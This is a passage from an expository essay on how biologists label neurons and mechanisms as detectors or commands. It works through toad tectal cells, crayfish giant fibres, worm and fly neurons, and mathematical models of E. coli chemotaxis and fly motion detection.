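The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began in the 1960s by studying the behaviour that Lettvin and colleagues had left out. He moved black cardboard shapes around a toad at a constant speed and counted how often it turned toward them. If he lengthened a small square in the direction of its movement, the toad turned more often, up to a limit. If he lengthened it at right angles to its movement, the toad turned less often or not at all. His laboratory called the first kind of stripe a "worm" and the second an "anti-worm". The same horizontal stripe was a worm when it moved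 sideways and an anti-worm when it moved up or down.

The toads snapped at the leading end of a black stripe on a white background, where a worm's head would be. When the stripe was white on a black background, they snapped at the trailing end and usually missed. Ewert explains in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that the toad aims at the place where the scene gets darker, which is the front of a black stripe and the back of a white one. The description "it aims at the worm's head" fits nearly everything a toad does in a garden, but it wrongly predicts that the toad will snap at the front of the white stripe.

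Having measured the behaviour, Ewert and his colleagues looked for cells whose firing rose and fell with it. Cells in the retina did not match, but T5.2 cells in the tectum, the main visual area of the midbrain, matched quite well. Later recordings from freely moving toads are better evidence, because they show the cell's firing and the behaviour at the same time. When a worm-like stripe came into view, a T5.2 cell fired faster and faster, and the toad turned toward the stripe just after the firing peaked. When the stripe was close and in front of the toad, the cell fired a quick burst, then stopped as the toad snapped. An anti-worm produced one or two impulses, and the toad sat still.

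Free movement also changed what some cells appeared to detect. In toads paralysed with a drug, the tectal cells responded to an object's apparent size, so a small object nearby had the same effect as a large one far away. In freely moving toads, the cells responded to the object's actual size. Anyone who had recorded only from paralysed toads would have described these cells wrongly, and recordings from motionless frogs may be misleading in the same way.

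When a toad was inattentive and ignored the worm, its T5.2 cells fired only weakly, but still more for a worm than for an anti-worm. This gives some support to both labels. The cells still distinguished the stimuli when the toad wasn't going to act, as a detector should, but how strongly they fired depended on whether the toad was ready to hunt.

Lesions showed that the selectivity comes from the pretectum, a region just in front of the tectum that inhibits tectal cells. After the researchers destroyed the pretectum on one side, the T5.2 cell they had been recording fired strongly at an anti-worm, and the toad hunted the anti-worm. Toads with such lesions treat every moving object as prey and no longer flee. The cell and the toad lost their selectivity together, as one would expect if the cell helps to drive the turn. But the lesion also removed the inhibition of many other tectal cells,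 so we can't conclude from this that T5.2 cells in particular were responsible.

Ewert also stimulated toads' brains with electric current. Stimulating the layer of the tectum that contains the prey-selective cells made toads snap or turn toward the corresponding part of their surroundings, although nothing was there. Stimulating the pretectum made them back away or escape. However, current from an electrode spreads to neighbouring cells and to fibres that only pass through the region, so researchers can use these results to infer what a region can do, but not what any one type of cell does. Stimulating the striatum, in the forebrain, had no effect without prey, but it made an inattentive toad respond when prey was present. A researcher who tested only without prey would have wrongly concluded that the striatum has no role in hunting.

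Ewert accepts the name "prey detector" for T5.2 cells, although they respond preferentially, not exclusively, to prey-like shapes. Their fibres run to the part of the brain that controls the jaw and tongue. He compares the mechanism that releases a response to the two-faced god Janus, because it has a sensory side and a motor side. Each T5 cell covers about 25 degrees of the visual field, which is much too coarse to aim a tongue, so the toad probably locates its prey from the overlap between the areas that many cells cover. In his account, T5.2 cells also have to combine with other types of cell to select a turn or a snap.

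What a toad treats as prey can also change. Toads that repeatedly receive mealworms from a person's hand begin to hunt large moving objects, including hands. If researchers then inactivate a forebrain area involved in this learning, the original preference for worm-like shapes returns. "Prey" therefore describes what the toad currently hunts, and the cells' tuning can shift when that changes.

Researchers now do similar experiments on zebrafish larvae, which are small and transparent enough for a microscope to follow the activity of cells throughout the brain. *Visuomotor Transformations Underlying Hunting Behavior in Zebrafish* (2015) explains that activity and behaviour are recorded together because a stimulus such as prey doesn't trigger a response every time. The recordings rely on proteins that glow more brightly when a cell is active, but the brightness can also change when the fish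 moves. *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection* (2017) checks for this by repeating the recordings with a protein whose brightness doesn't depend on the cell's activity. That protein did not get brighter before the larva turned its eyes inward to hunt, so movement probably didn't cause the signals in the original recordings.

That study found cells in the pretectum that became active when a single-celled prey animal was near, and examined them as a possible link between seeing prey and the brain's feeding centre. If these cells help both to start the hunt and to prepare the fish to feed, "prey nearby" describes their role better than any single instruction would. Stimulating the pretectum in toads causes escape, so a brain region's label in one species is a poor guide to its role in another.

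### Command neurons in the crayfish

A crayfish escapes sudden danger by flexing its tail fast enough to shoot through the water. In 1938 and 1947, the physiologist Cornelis Wiersma published experiments on the four giant fibres that run along the crayfish's nerve cord. In an adult, these fibres are 100 to 200 micrometres thick, which is large enough to separate them by hand and stimulate them individually. A single electrical impulse in any of them produced the complete tail flip. Wiersma called such cells command neurons, and over the next decades physiologists applied the name to many cells in other animals.

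Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, complained that most people used "command neuron" for any cell that evoked some behaviour when an experimenter stimulated it, whether or not the animal ever used the cell that way. They were thinking of a giant neuron they had worked on in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which they recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (Kupfermann and Weiss, 1990). Its connections were so extensive that it seemed an ideal candidate, but stimulating it only changed the strength of activity that was already going on and never started any behaviour. Meanwhile, other researchers were calling its counterparts in related animals command neurons.

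Kupfermann and Weiss proposed that a command neuron should be both necessary and sufficient for starting a particular behaviour, and they set out how to test this:

1. Record from the neuron to find out how it fires when the stimulus arrives and the animal responds.
2. Remove the neuron and check that the stimulus no longer produces the response. This shows that the neuron is necessary.
3. Make the neuron fire in its normal pattern and check that the complete response follows. This shows that it is sufficient.

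A cell fails the third step if it evokes a behaviour only when an experimenter drives it far faster than it ever fires naturally. A group of neurons can pass the tests together even when no single member does. Kupfermann and Weiss called such a group a command system. Its members are command elements if they evoke part of the behaviour on their own, and modulatory elements if they only alter what the others produce.

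The crayfish's giant neurons are the best-known test of this definition. In 1972 Jeff Wine and Franklin Krasne carried out the first step by implanting electrodes in freely moving crayfish. A sharp tap on the abdomen fired the lateral giants, one of the two pairs, and the animal pitched upward and forward. A tap near the head fired the medial giants, and the animal shot straight backward. Both responses began after about 4 milliseconds. The third step was essentially Wiersma's experiment, since a giant usually fires only one impulse in a natural escape. The second step is the hardest, because removing a cell that runs the length of the animal damages much else. In 1981 G. C. Olson and Krasne instead used an electric current to keep the lateral giants from firing, and sensory signals that normally set off the fast tail flip failed to do so.

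The lateral giants pass this test for the fast tail flip that follows a sudden touch at the rear, but not for escape in general. Wine and Krasne also saw tail flips in which no giant fired, mostly after more gradual stimuli. These flips began after about 200 milliseconds, and the animal could adjust their direction. *The giant escape neurons of crayfish* (2022) reports that young crayfish escaped 44 to 50 percent of attacks by dragonfly nymphs when their first response used the giants, and 20 percent when it didn't. Crayfish that were caught often freed themselves with a series of tail flips that didn't need the giants, which raised the overall escape rate to about 80 percent.

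Whether a cell is necessary therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the behaviour. The definition could be circular, because if "the fast tail flip" just meant "the one the giants cause", the giants would be necessary by definition. One can avoid this here because an observer can tell most of the tail flips apart by their delay, their direction and which joints bend, without recording from the nerve cord. For many behaviours, nobody has found such clear differences.

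The lateral giants are command neurons, but Wiersma might well have named them sudden-touch detectors if he had recorded from them before he stimulated them. Sensory signals from different parts of the tail excite these cells most when the signals arrive together, and noticeably less when they arrive half a millisecond apart. A sudden attack, unlike a slow disturbance, produces signals that arrive together.

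The way the crayfish uses its lateral giants favors the word "command." Crayfish are less likely to make this kind of escape while they are eating. Krasne and Lee traced the effect to weaker transmission from the sensory cells to the lateral giants, while the sensory cells and the muscles' own nerve circuits worked as usual. They suggest that the animal controls its escape at this point because the lateral giants serve only this one response. If so, blocking them stops the escape without making the crayfish insensitive to touch. "Flip the tail" is too narrow a description of what the giants do, because the same impulse also blocks sensors that would otherwise make the tail resist the bend, suppresses the touch signals that the movement creates, and extends a pair of scales on the head that probably help with steering or thrust.

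### Problems with "necessary and sufficient"

By 1990 Kupfermann and Weiss had acknowledged that their definition had problems, although many researchers had found it useful. In a 1986 commentary, Janis Weeks had called the concept "good in theory, difficult to justify in practice". Another commentator that year had asked whether neurons other than command neurons could also meet the criteria.

Showing that cells are sufficient and necessary for a response probably doesn't show that they command it. An electric shock to the sensory fibres from the calf muscle makes the muscle contract, much as a tap on its tendon would, and cutting the fibres abolishes the reflex. The fibres therefore pass both tests, but few people would say that a muscle's stretch sensors command it to contract. The muscle's motor neurons, taken as a group, pass as well. The tests show that a set of cells lies on the only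 route from a stimulus to a response, which is true of every stage when the stages form a single chain. The tests therefore can't replace the search for a second cause or a second use of a cell's signal.

The tests can also exclude cells that do trigger a behaviour. Suppose that either of two cells can set off a turn, and that each does so independently on 90 percent of the occasions when danger appears. The animal then turns on

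$$1 - (1 - 0.9)^2 = 0.99$$

or 99 percent of occasions. If a researcher destroys one of the cells, it still turns on 90 percent. The difference would be easy to miss in a few dozen trials, and the destroyed cell would fail the test of necessity although it had been triggering turns all along. Fish may be in roughly this position. They have a pair of giant cells, the Mauthner cells, that drive their fastest escapes, but parallel cells can produce slower ones.

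Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) trace such mistakes to a misuse of formal logic. In logic, "A is necessary and sufficient for B" means that A and B always occur together. Biologists usually use the phrase more loosely, to mean that an animal without the cell fails to respond to some stimulus and that activating the cell produces the response. Yoshihara and Yoshihara argue that these two findings don't match, and that the confusion has led biologists to discredit command neurons and other potentially important cells. The objection seems right about the word "necessary". Destroying a cell shows that it is needed for the response to that stimulus under those conditions, while activating it shows that its firing can produce the behaviour without the stimulus. Both findings are useful, but neither implies that the behaviour never happens without the cell.

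### Reversing a worm's response to an odour

Recording and stimulation usually leave the connection between a stimulus and its response intact. Experiments on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, can change that connection. The worms normally crawl toward diacetyl, a chemical that smells of butter. They detect it with the receptor protein ODR-10, in a pair of sensory neurons called AWA. Another pair, AWB, detects repellents and makes the worms retreat.

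In 1997 Emily Troemel and colleagues took worms that ignored diacetyl because they lacked working ODR-10, and gave them the receptor in AWB instead of AWA. These worms avoided diacetyl. The receptor was the same, so whether a worm approached or retreated depended on which neuron had the receptor.

The obvious conclusion, and a reasonable one, is that the receptor is the detector and AWB's activity is a command to retreat. But a perceptual description also predicts the retreat. In ordinary worms, AWB is active when something harmful is around, so its activity may mean "harmful", and the altered worms may retreat because they misperceive diacetyl. The experiment does rule out the view that AWB's activity stands for particular chemicals, regardless of how the worm responds to them, because the altered worms treat diacetyl, which worms normally approach, just like the usual repellents.

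One of the worm's AWC neurons normally guides it toward certain odours, including butanone. In 2008, Makoto Tsunozaki and colleagues found that worms with a mutation in an enzyme that acts in this neuron's output fibre crawled away from these odours instead. Changing another signalling pathway, which regulates how the neuron releases its chemical messengers, also reversed the preference. The neuron's calcium level, a common measure of activity, still responded to the odour as it does in ordinary worms, so the difference seems to lie in how the neuron passes on its signal.

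This result is a serious problem for labelling cells from recordings alone. The recordings from the two kinds of worm looked the same, but the worms behaved in opposite ways. "Attractive odour" would have described the signal well in one kind of worm and badly in the other. A probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the odour from the neuron's activity, would have worked equally well in both. However, calcium is only one measure of what a neuron does, and recording the messengers it released might have shown the difference. The reversal may also matter outside the laboratory, since ordinary worms can learn to avoid an odour they used to approach.

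### Visual cells that set off whole behaviours in flies

In fruit flies, researchers can activate one type of cell without disturbing its neighbours. They alter the flies' genes so that only those cells contain a light-sensitive protein, and switch the cells on with a lamp. In 2016 Ming Wu and colleagues did this with cells that carry signals from the fly's visual system to its central brain. They described 22 types, each sending its fibres to its own small region.

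These cells are sensory by the usual standards, but activating several of the types set off recognisable behaviours in freely moving flies. One type made them jump and another made them walk backward. Flies also do these things when a dark shape expands in front of them as if about to hit them. Wu and colleagues then recorded from both types and found that they responded to expanding shapes. A third type responded to the movement of small objects instead. When the researchers activated a type on only one side of the brain, flies turned toward that side or away from it, depending on the type.

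The two methods together made a much stronger case than either alone. Stimulation showed that the cells can cause a jump or a retreat, and recording showed that they are active in the situations in which flies jump or retreat. But the lamp switches on all the cells of a type at once, across the whole field of view, which few natural objects would do, so the response may be stronger or cruder than the one the cells normally produce. It is also hard to interpret the cell types that had no visible effect when stimulated. Their signals might serve perception without being tied to any action, or they might cause actions only under conditions the experiment lacked, such as the presence of food or a mate.

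Some cells further along respond strongly to what the fly sees only when a particular action would be useful. Jan Ache and colleagues (2019) studied two types of neuron that run from the fly's brain to the nerve cord that controls its legs. Activating either type makes a fly extend its legs as if to land, and silencing it impairs landing. The faster the neurons fire, the further the legs extend, so they look like command neurons. They also respond to an approaching surface, as detectors do, but much more weakly when the fly isn't flying. A researcher who recorded only from resting flies could have concluded that these neurons hardly respond to vision.

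A single worm neuron can carry different signals in different places. In 2012 Michael Hendricks and colleagues recorded from the neuron RIA, which receives signals from the senses and from the motor neurons that move the worm's head. Activity in separate parts of its fibre followed the head's bends to either side, while sensory input changed activity along the whole fibre, and the two kinds of signal added together. Whether RIA looks sensory or motor depends on where along the fibre one measures, and an average over the whole cell would hide most of the motor signal.

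Such mixtures seem to be common. Adam Atanas and colleagues (2023) recorded from neurons throughout the heads of freely moving worms and related each neuron's activity to behaviour. Many types of neuron tracked several aspects of behaviour at once, and some reflected the worm's recent behaviour as well as its current behaviour. When a worm's overall state changed, the relation between many neurons and its movements changed too, so a label that fitted one of these neurons at the start of a recording could be wrong by the end.

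## Mathematical models of two well-known responses

For a few automatic responses, researchers have both an equation that predicts the behaviour well and good evidence about the parts that produce it. Two of the best-studied are the way *E. coli* adapts to a constant concentration of attractant and the way a fly turns with a moving scene. In both cases, people who accept the same equation still give different descriptions of what the underlying process does.

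### How *E. coli* returns to its usual rate of tumbling

Bacteria go back to their usual rate of tumbling once the concentration of attractant stops changing, even if it is now much higher. Biologists call this adaptation. It keeps the cells sensitive, because a cell that stopped tumbling altogether in rich surroundings could not tumble less if the concentration rose further. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online course, notes that *E. coli* can sense gradients against background concentrations that span five orders of magnitude.

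Adaptation depends on methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors. The enzyme CheR adds these tags and the enzyme CheB removes them. More tags make CheA, the enzyme whose activity leads to tumbling, more active, while attractant makes it less active. Let $m$ be the average number of tags per receptor and $A$ the activity of CheA. The simplest model assumes that CheR adds tags at a constant rate $a$, because there are far more receptors than it can handle at once. It also assumes that CheB removes tags only from active receptors, so that it removes them at a rate $bA$. Then

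$$\frac{dm}{dt} = a - bA$$

At rest $m$ is constant, so $A = a/b$ whatever the concentration of attractant. If more attractant pushes $A$ below $a/b$, CheR adds tags faster than CheB removes them, and $m$ rises until $A$ returns to $a/b$. If the attractant disappears, $A$ jumps above $a/b$, and $m$ falls until $A$ returns to the same value.

This is a simplified form of an equation from Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, which allows for a limit on how fast CheB can work:

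$$\frac{dm}{dt} = V_R - V_B\,\frac{A}{K + A}$$

$V_R$ and $V_B$ are the top speeds of the two enzymes, and $K$ is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. When $A$ is much smaller than $K$, this reduces to the simple model with $a = V_R$ and $b = V_B/K$. The resting activity is $K V_R/(V_B - V_R)$, which again doesn't depend on the concentration.

Exact adaptation depends on the assumption that CheB removes tags only from active receptors. Biocircuits analyzes a version in which CheB also removes them from inactive receptors. Attractant makes more of the tagged receptors inactive, so CheB's total rate no longer depends on $A$ alone, and the resting activity shifts with the attractant concentration. Such a cell could return exactly to its usual activity only if its enzyme levels happened to be right for a particular pair of concentrations.

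### One equation with four names

Researchers have called this process memory, adaptation, a measurement of change over time, and integral feedback. To see how one equation can earn all these names, suppose that attractant lowers CheA's activity by an amount $L$ and that $A = m - L$ in suitable units. The real relation isn't a straight line, but this is a fair approximation for small changes. Solving the equation then gives

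$$A(t) = \frac{a}{b} - \left[L(t) - \bar{L}(t)\right], \qquad \bar{L}(t) = \int_0^\infty b\,e^{-bs}\,L(t-s)\,ds$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is an average of past values of $L$ in which recent values count most. The number of tags is $m = a/b + \bar{L}$. People call it a memory because it stores this average.

Suppose $a/b$ is 10, $1/b$ is 10 seconds and $L$ suddenly rises by 4. Activity drops to 6, then recovers to about 8.5 after 10 seconds and 9.8 after 30 seconds. This recovery, called adaptation, happens because the average catches up with the new value of $L$. If $L$ instead rises steadily by 0.1 per second, as it might for a cell swimming up a gradient, the average stays 1 unit behind $L$, and activity settles at 9 for as long as the rise continues. A faster rise would lower activity further, so activity measures how fast $L$ is changing.

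The fourth name comes from engineering. Adding up both sides of the original equation over time gives

$$m(t) = m(0) + b\int_0^t \left(\frac{a}{b} - A\right)dt'$$

The number of tags is therefore a running total of how far, and for how long, activity has been away from its resting level. A car's cruise control works the same way. While the car is too slow, the controller keeps opening the throttle, so it can hold the set speed on a hill without measuring the slope. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains this kind of control. They also argued that any system that adapts perfectly without finely tuned parameters must contain it in some form. Roughly, this is because something in the cell has to change to make up for each new concentration, and it must stop changing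 only when activity is back at its resting level.

All four names are mathematically correct, but they suggest different purposes. In a car, any departure from the set speed is a failure. A bacterium that held its CheA activity perfectly constant would never lengthen a run, and so could not find food. The cell navigates by the temporary departures that a control engineer would want to eliminate. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* (2006) treats perfect adaptation as a consequence of how the cell senses changes over time. But a steady resting level is also useful, since the motors respond to CheY-P only within a narrow range. The equation does not determine which of these effects is the purpose and which is a by-product.

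### Testing the model by changing the amount of CheR

Barkai and Leibler's main claim was that adaptation does not require precise amounts of each protein. They simulated 6,157 altered versions of their full model, which has several tags per receptor. When they randomly doubled or halved every parameter at once, over 80 percent of the altered cells still returned to within 15 percent of their earlier activity. The time this took varied a great deal.

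Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested this in living cells in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*. They engineered *E. coli* so that a chemical controlled how much CheR the cells made, then filmed the cells before and after adding a saturating dose of attractant. The table shows some of the results, using Biocircuits' readings of the published graphs. A precision of 1 means the cells returned exactly to their earlier tumbling rate.

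| CheR, compared with normal | Precision of adaptation | Time to adapt (minutes) | Tumbles per second before the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 times | 1.13 | 22 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times | 0.82 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 3.3 times | 0.99 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 5.7 times | 0.98 | 1 | 0.65 |

Across the points Biocircuits reproduces, precision stayed between 0.82 and 1.16 with no clear trend, while the time to adapt fell by a factor of more than 20. These points cover a fifteenfold range of CheR, although Biocircuits' text describes it as about a hundredfold.

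The simple equation also predicts the adaptation times fairly well. A saturating dose brings $A$ close to zero, so $m$ rises at a rate of about $a$, and adaptation time should be inversely proportional to the amount of CheR. Cells with normal CheR took about 10 minutes to adapt. The equation therefore predicts about 26 minutes at 0.4 times the normal amount and about 3 minutes at 3.3 times, and Alon and colleagues measured 22 and 3. This supports the model more strongly than precision alone, because a different mechanism could also return cells to their old rate without producing the measured times.

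*Imprecision of adaptation in Escherichia coli chemotaxis* reports that adaptation becomes less precise as the concentration of attractant rises, so "whatever the concentration" is an idealisation. Robust adaptation also does not guarantee robust navigation, because a cell can return reliably to a resting rate that is bad for finding food. When researchers varied both enzymes and measured how well cells gathered toward aspartate, the cells did best at a particular ratio of CheR to CheB.

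### Opposite chemistry in *Bacillus subtilis*

The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* also runs and tumbles, and it runs for longer when attractant increases. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Rao, Kirby and Arkin, 2004) describes how most of its chemistry works in the opposite way to that of *E. coli*. In *B. subtilis*, attractant makes CheA more active instead of less active, and CheY-P promotes runs instead of tumbles, so the two reversals cancel out. Without CheY, *E. coli* only runs and *B. subtilis* only tumbles.

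The two species also store their memory differently. In *E. coli* it is the total number of tags. In Rao and colleagues' model of *B. subtilis*, what matters is where the tags are. A tag at one position on the receptor, number 630, raises CheA's activity, and a tag at position 637 lowers it. The memory is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta m = m_{630} - m_{637}$$

When attractant raises activity, tags disappear from 630 and appear at 637 until activity returns to normal. $\Delta m$ goes up when activity is too low and down when it is too high, just as $m$ does in *E. coli*. In the simplified notation above, the result is $A = a/b + (L - \bar{L})$, with a plus sign where *E. coli* has a minus. Rao and colleagues call this the "same software, different machine code", comparing it to running one program on two kinds of computer.

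The comparison shows that labeling a protein by its family can be misleading. CheY in *B. subtilis* is closely related to CheY in *E. coli*, and Rao and colleagues report that CheR and CheB from either species work in the other. But CheY-P is not the "tumble" signal in *B. subtilis* that it is in *E. coli*, and a high level does not indicate that conditions are failing to improve.

The evidence for identical "software" is weaker than the evidence for opposite chemistry. Rao and colleagues inferred many of the connections in *B. subtilis* from mutants instead of measuring them directly. They also designed their model to adapt robustly, so its robust adaptation isn't an independent finding. After attractant is added or removed, real cells lose tags quickly and then regain them slowly. The model doesn't reproduce this, since its losses at one position always match the gains at the other.

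Whether the two species perform the same function also depends on how precisely that function is described. *E. coli* cannot tumble without CheR or run without CheB. *B. subtilis* can still do both when either enzyme is deleted, although it no longer adapts precisely. Rao and colleagues attribute this to two extra feedback loops, which in their model also keep the resting level of CheY-P steady when enzyme levels vary. Both species return to their resting level, but probably only *B. subtilis* keeps that level constant despite changes in its own proteins.

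### What the bacterial response might be best at

The simple model compares the present with an average of the past. Measurements on *E. coli* give a more detailed picture of how much each past moment counts. *Chemotactic drift speed for bacterial motility pattern with two alternating turning events* uses this typical formula for the weight of the concentration a time $T$ ago:

$$R(T) = W\lambda\,e^{-\lambda T}\left[1 - \frac{\lambda T}{2} - \left(\frac{\lambda T}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

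$W$ sets the strength of the response, and $\lambda$ is the usual rate of tumbling. A positive weight means a higher concentration at that moment makes a tumble less likely now. The weights change sign at $T \approx 1.24/\lambda$. If runs last a second on average, high concentrations during the last 1.2 seconds make a tumble less likely, and earlier ones make it more likely. The weights add up to zero, so a constant concentration has no effect, as adaptation requires.

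To find out what the response is for, researchers have asked which weights would best serve some goal and compared them with the measured weights. In 2005 Damon Clark and Lars Grant considered two goals, climbing a gradient quickly and staying near the peak. They found that weights that were good for climbing were bad for staying, and that a compromise between the two goals came close to the measured response.

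Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola proposed a different goal in 2010. They assumed that bacteria can't know what surroundings they will meet, and looked for the response that guarantees the highest minimum intake of attractant across all possible patterns of concentration. This response also resembled the measured one. *Optimal Noise Filtering* takes the goal to be good navigation when the signal is noisy. A cell that averages over a longer time gets a more reliable signal, but that signal is older and less useful for deciding when to turn.

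How fast a cell can climb a chemical gradient depends on how much information it has about whether the concentration is rising. In 2021, Henry Mattingly and colleagues found that *E. coli* climbs almost as fast as its information allows. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) compared the information that cells acquire with what they could get from the molecules that reach their receptors. Earlier researchers had argued that the random arrival of molecules limits how well the cells sense, but Mattingly and colleagues found that the cells are far from that limit. *E. coli* therefore seems to make near-optimal use of the information it collects, even though it collects much less than it could.

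An optimal response also depends on the environment. Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, simulated a "speculator" that compares the current concentration with its long-term average. The speculator tumbles persistently, and so stays where it is, if the current concentration is higher, and swims away if it is lower. When food was patchy and the patches changed slowly, this strategy did as well as *E. coli*'s, and it explains how another bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, behaves when grown with oxygen. Both strategies use a comparison that one could describe as "better than before", but the result makes *E. coli* run for longer and the speculator stay put, so the description of the comparison doesn't determine the command.

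If a measured response matches the ideal response for a particular goal, that is some evidence that natural selection favoured the goal. The evidence is fairly weak here because several goals predict similar weights, and each researcher chose a goal already knowing the measured weights. A better test would be to reward some populations for climbing quickly and others for staying near a source, and see whether their weights evolved in the predicted directions. Until someone does this, what the response was selected for will remain less certain than its chemistry.

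### How a fly could detect motion with two receptors

If a striped drum turns to the right around a fly, the fly turns right too. Biologists call this the optomotor response. *From Photons to Behaviors* explains why it helps a fly stay on course in flight. When a gust turns the fly to the left, the scene appears to sweep to the right, and the fly cancels the gust's effect by turning with the scene.

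No single light receptor can tell the fly which way the scene is moving. As *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* points out, a receptor responds to a passing bar in the same way whichever direction the bar comes from. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a way to get the direction from two neighbouring receptors. They based it on the optomotor response of a beetle, and according to *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* it has since predicted a wide range of behaviour and neural activity in flies. In its simplest form, the output is

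$$R(t) = x_1(t-\tau)\,x_2(t) - x_1(t)\,x_2(t-\tau)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the signals from the left and right receptors, measured as differences from the average brightness, and $\tau$ is a short delay. The first product is large when something reaches the left receptor and then, a time $\tau$ later, the right one. The second is large when the order is reversed.

Suppose the delay is one time step and a spot produces a signal of 1 for one step as it passes a receptor. The table gives the output at the moment of the second signal.

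| What happens | First product | Second product | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spot passes the left receptor, then the right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A spot passes the right receptor, then the left | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both receptors light up at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A spot twice as strong passes left, then right | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The left receptor brightens, then the right one darkens | −1 | 0 | −1 |

According to the last row, a brightening on the left followed by a darkening on the right should have the same effect as motion to the left. Hassenstein and Reichardt's beetles did turn in the predicted direction when shown such sequences, which is good evidence that the nervous system does something like multiplication. People also report seeing reversed motion in similar displays.

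One can work out the average output for regular stripes too. If the stripes repeat every $\lambda_s$ degrees, have contrast $C$ and move at speed $v$, and the receptors are $\varphi$ degrees apart, it is

$$\bar{R} = C^2 \,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\varphi}{\lambda_s}\right)\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi v\tau}{\lambda_s}\right)$$

Doubling the contrast at the same speed makes the output four times as large. The last factor depends on how many stripes pass per second, so it can be the same for wide stripes moving fast and narrow stripes moving slowly. If the stripes repeat in less than twice the distance between receptors, the first sine becomes negative and the output has the wrong sign. A fruit fly's receptors are about 5 degrees apart, so stripes that repeat every 8 degrees should make it turn against the motion. Experimenters have seen flies do this with very fine stripes.

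*A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* compares Hassenstein and Reichardt's model with the Barlow-Levick model, a different algorithm for detecting the direction of motion. Both models delay one receptor's signal and compare it with another's. In Hassenstein and Reichardt's model, the delayed signal amplifies the response to motion in the preferred direction, while in the Barlow-Levick model it suppresses the response to motion in the opposite direction. Later recordings from direction-selective cells in the fly found signs of both amplification and suppression in the same cells.

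### Motion perception or course control?

*Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* treats the formula as part of a method for estimating motion. However, the output is a poor estimate of speed. *Texture dependence of motion sensing and free flight behavior in blowflies* notes that the response depends on the pattern's contrast and layout as well as its speed, in both the fly and the model. If the output represents speed, it is badly wrong whenever the fly passes a surface with low contrast.

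For keeping a straight course, this matters much less. Suppose that a gust would turn the fly at a rate $D$, that the detectors' output is $g$ times the actual rate of turning $\Omega$, and that the fly corrects by $k$ times that output. Then

$$\Omega = D - kg\,\Omega, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Omega = \frac{D}{1 + kg}$$

If $kg$ is 9, the fly turns at a tenth of its uncorrected rate. Halving the contrast cuts $g$ to a quarter, so a speed read off the output would be wrong by a factor of four. The fly then turns at about 31 percent of its uncorrected rate. The correction is worse but still removes more than two thirds of the disturbance, because a controller like this mainly needs to get the direction right.

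Marr preferred something close to the control reading. In *Vision* he drew on work by Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio to describe the fly's vision as about five separate, inflexible and very fast systems that control its flight. One makes the fly land when the scene ahead expands quickly enough. Marr thought it very unlikely that a fly has an explicit representation of the world around it, such as a notion of a surface. He thought it had instead a few triggers and some quantities defined relative to its own body. He contrasted this with human vision, which he thought produces descriptions of shapes and surfaces that people can use for many purposes.

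Marr was describing the whole fly, and his account fits the complete optomotor loop better than it fits the individual detectors. *Nonlinear circuits* reports evidence that many animals combine the same kind of local motion signals in different ways for different behaviours. In *Texture dependence*, for example, a simulated fly avoids walls by comparing the motion signals from its two sides. If a detector's output can help to correct a course, avoid a wall and find prey, no single command covers all its uses. "Something is moving to the right here" describes the output better than a command does, even if the output's size is a bad guide to speed.

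A fly that always turned with the scene would have trouble turning on purpose, since every voluntary turn makes the scene sweep past and should trigger a correction. In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt twisted a hoverfly's head upside down and fixed it there, which exchanged its left and right eyes. In a stationary room, the fly spun in circles whenever it began to move, though it moved normally in the dark. If flies simply switched the response off during voluntary turns, it should have turned normally in the light too. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the fly compares the motion it sees with the motion its own turn should produce, and corrects for the difference. With the head reversed, the expected and actual motion had opposite signs, so each correction increased the difference. On this account, the signal that drives the correction represents turning that the fly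 didn't intend, so defining it requires mentioning what the fly was trying to do.

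## Systems in which every part is known

The equations for the bacterium and the fly leave out most of the parts. For the worm *C. elegans*, biologists have almost the opposite, a map of the parts and their connections. John White and colleagues published this map of the worm's nervous system in 1986, after tracing it through thousands of electron-microscope images of very thin slices. It shows the worm's neurons and the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another. If biologists could work out what each part does from a list of parts and connections alone, this should work best for the worm.

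### What the worm's wiring leaves out

A wiring diagram shows where a signal could pass, but often not how strong the signal is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured both directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons all contained a light-sensitive protein and a second protein that glows when the neuron is active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron in the head with a focused laser and recorded how the others responded.

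The study used 113 worms and covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. A pair counted as "functionally connected" if activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by any route. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, met this strict standard. "Functional" here means only that a signal gets through, and doesn't describe what the signal is for.

Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment from the wiring. They estimated the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from the genes that the two neurons express. The pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response did tend to respond more, but across all pairs, its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Many directly connected neurons did not respond to each other. The fit improved when the researchers fitted the strengths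 and signs to the data, but it was still poor, so wrong estimates of these values can't fully explain the simulation's errors.

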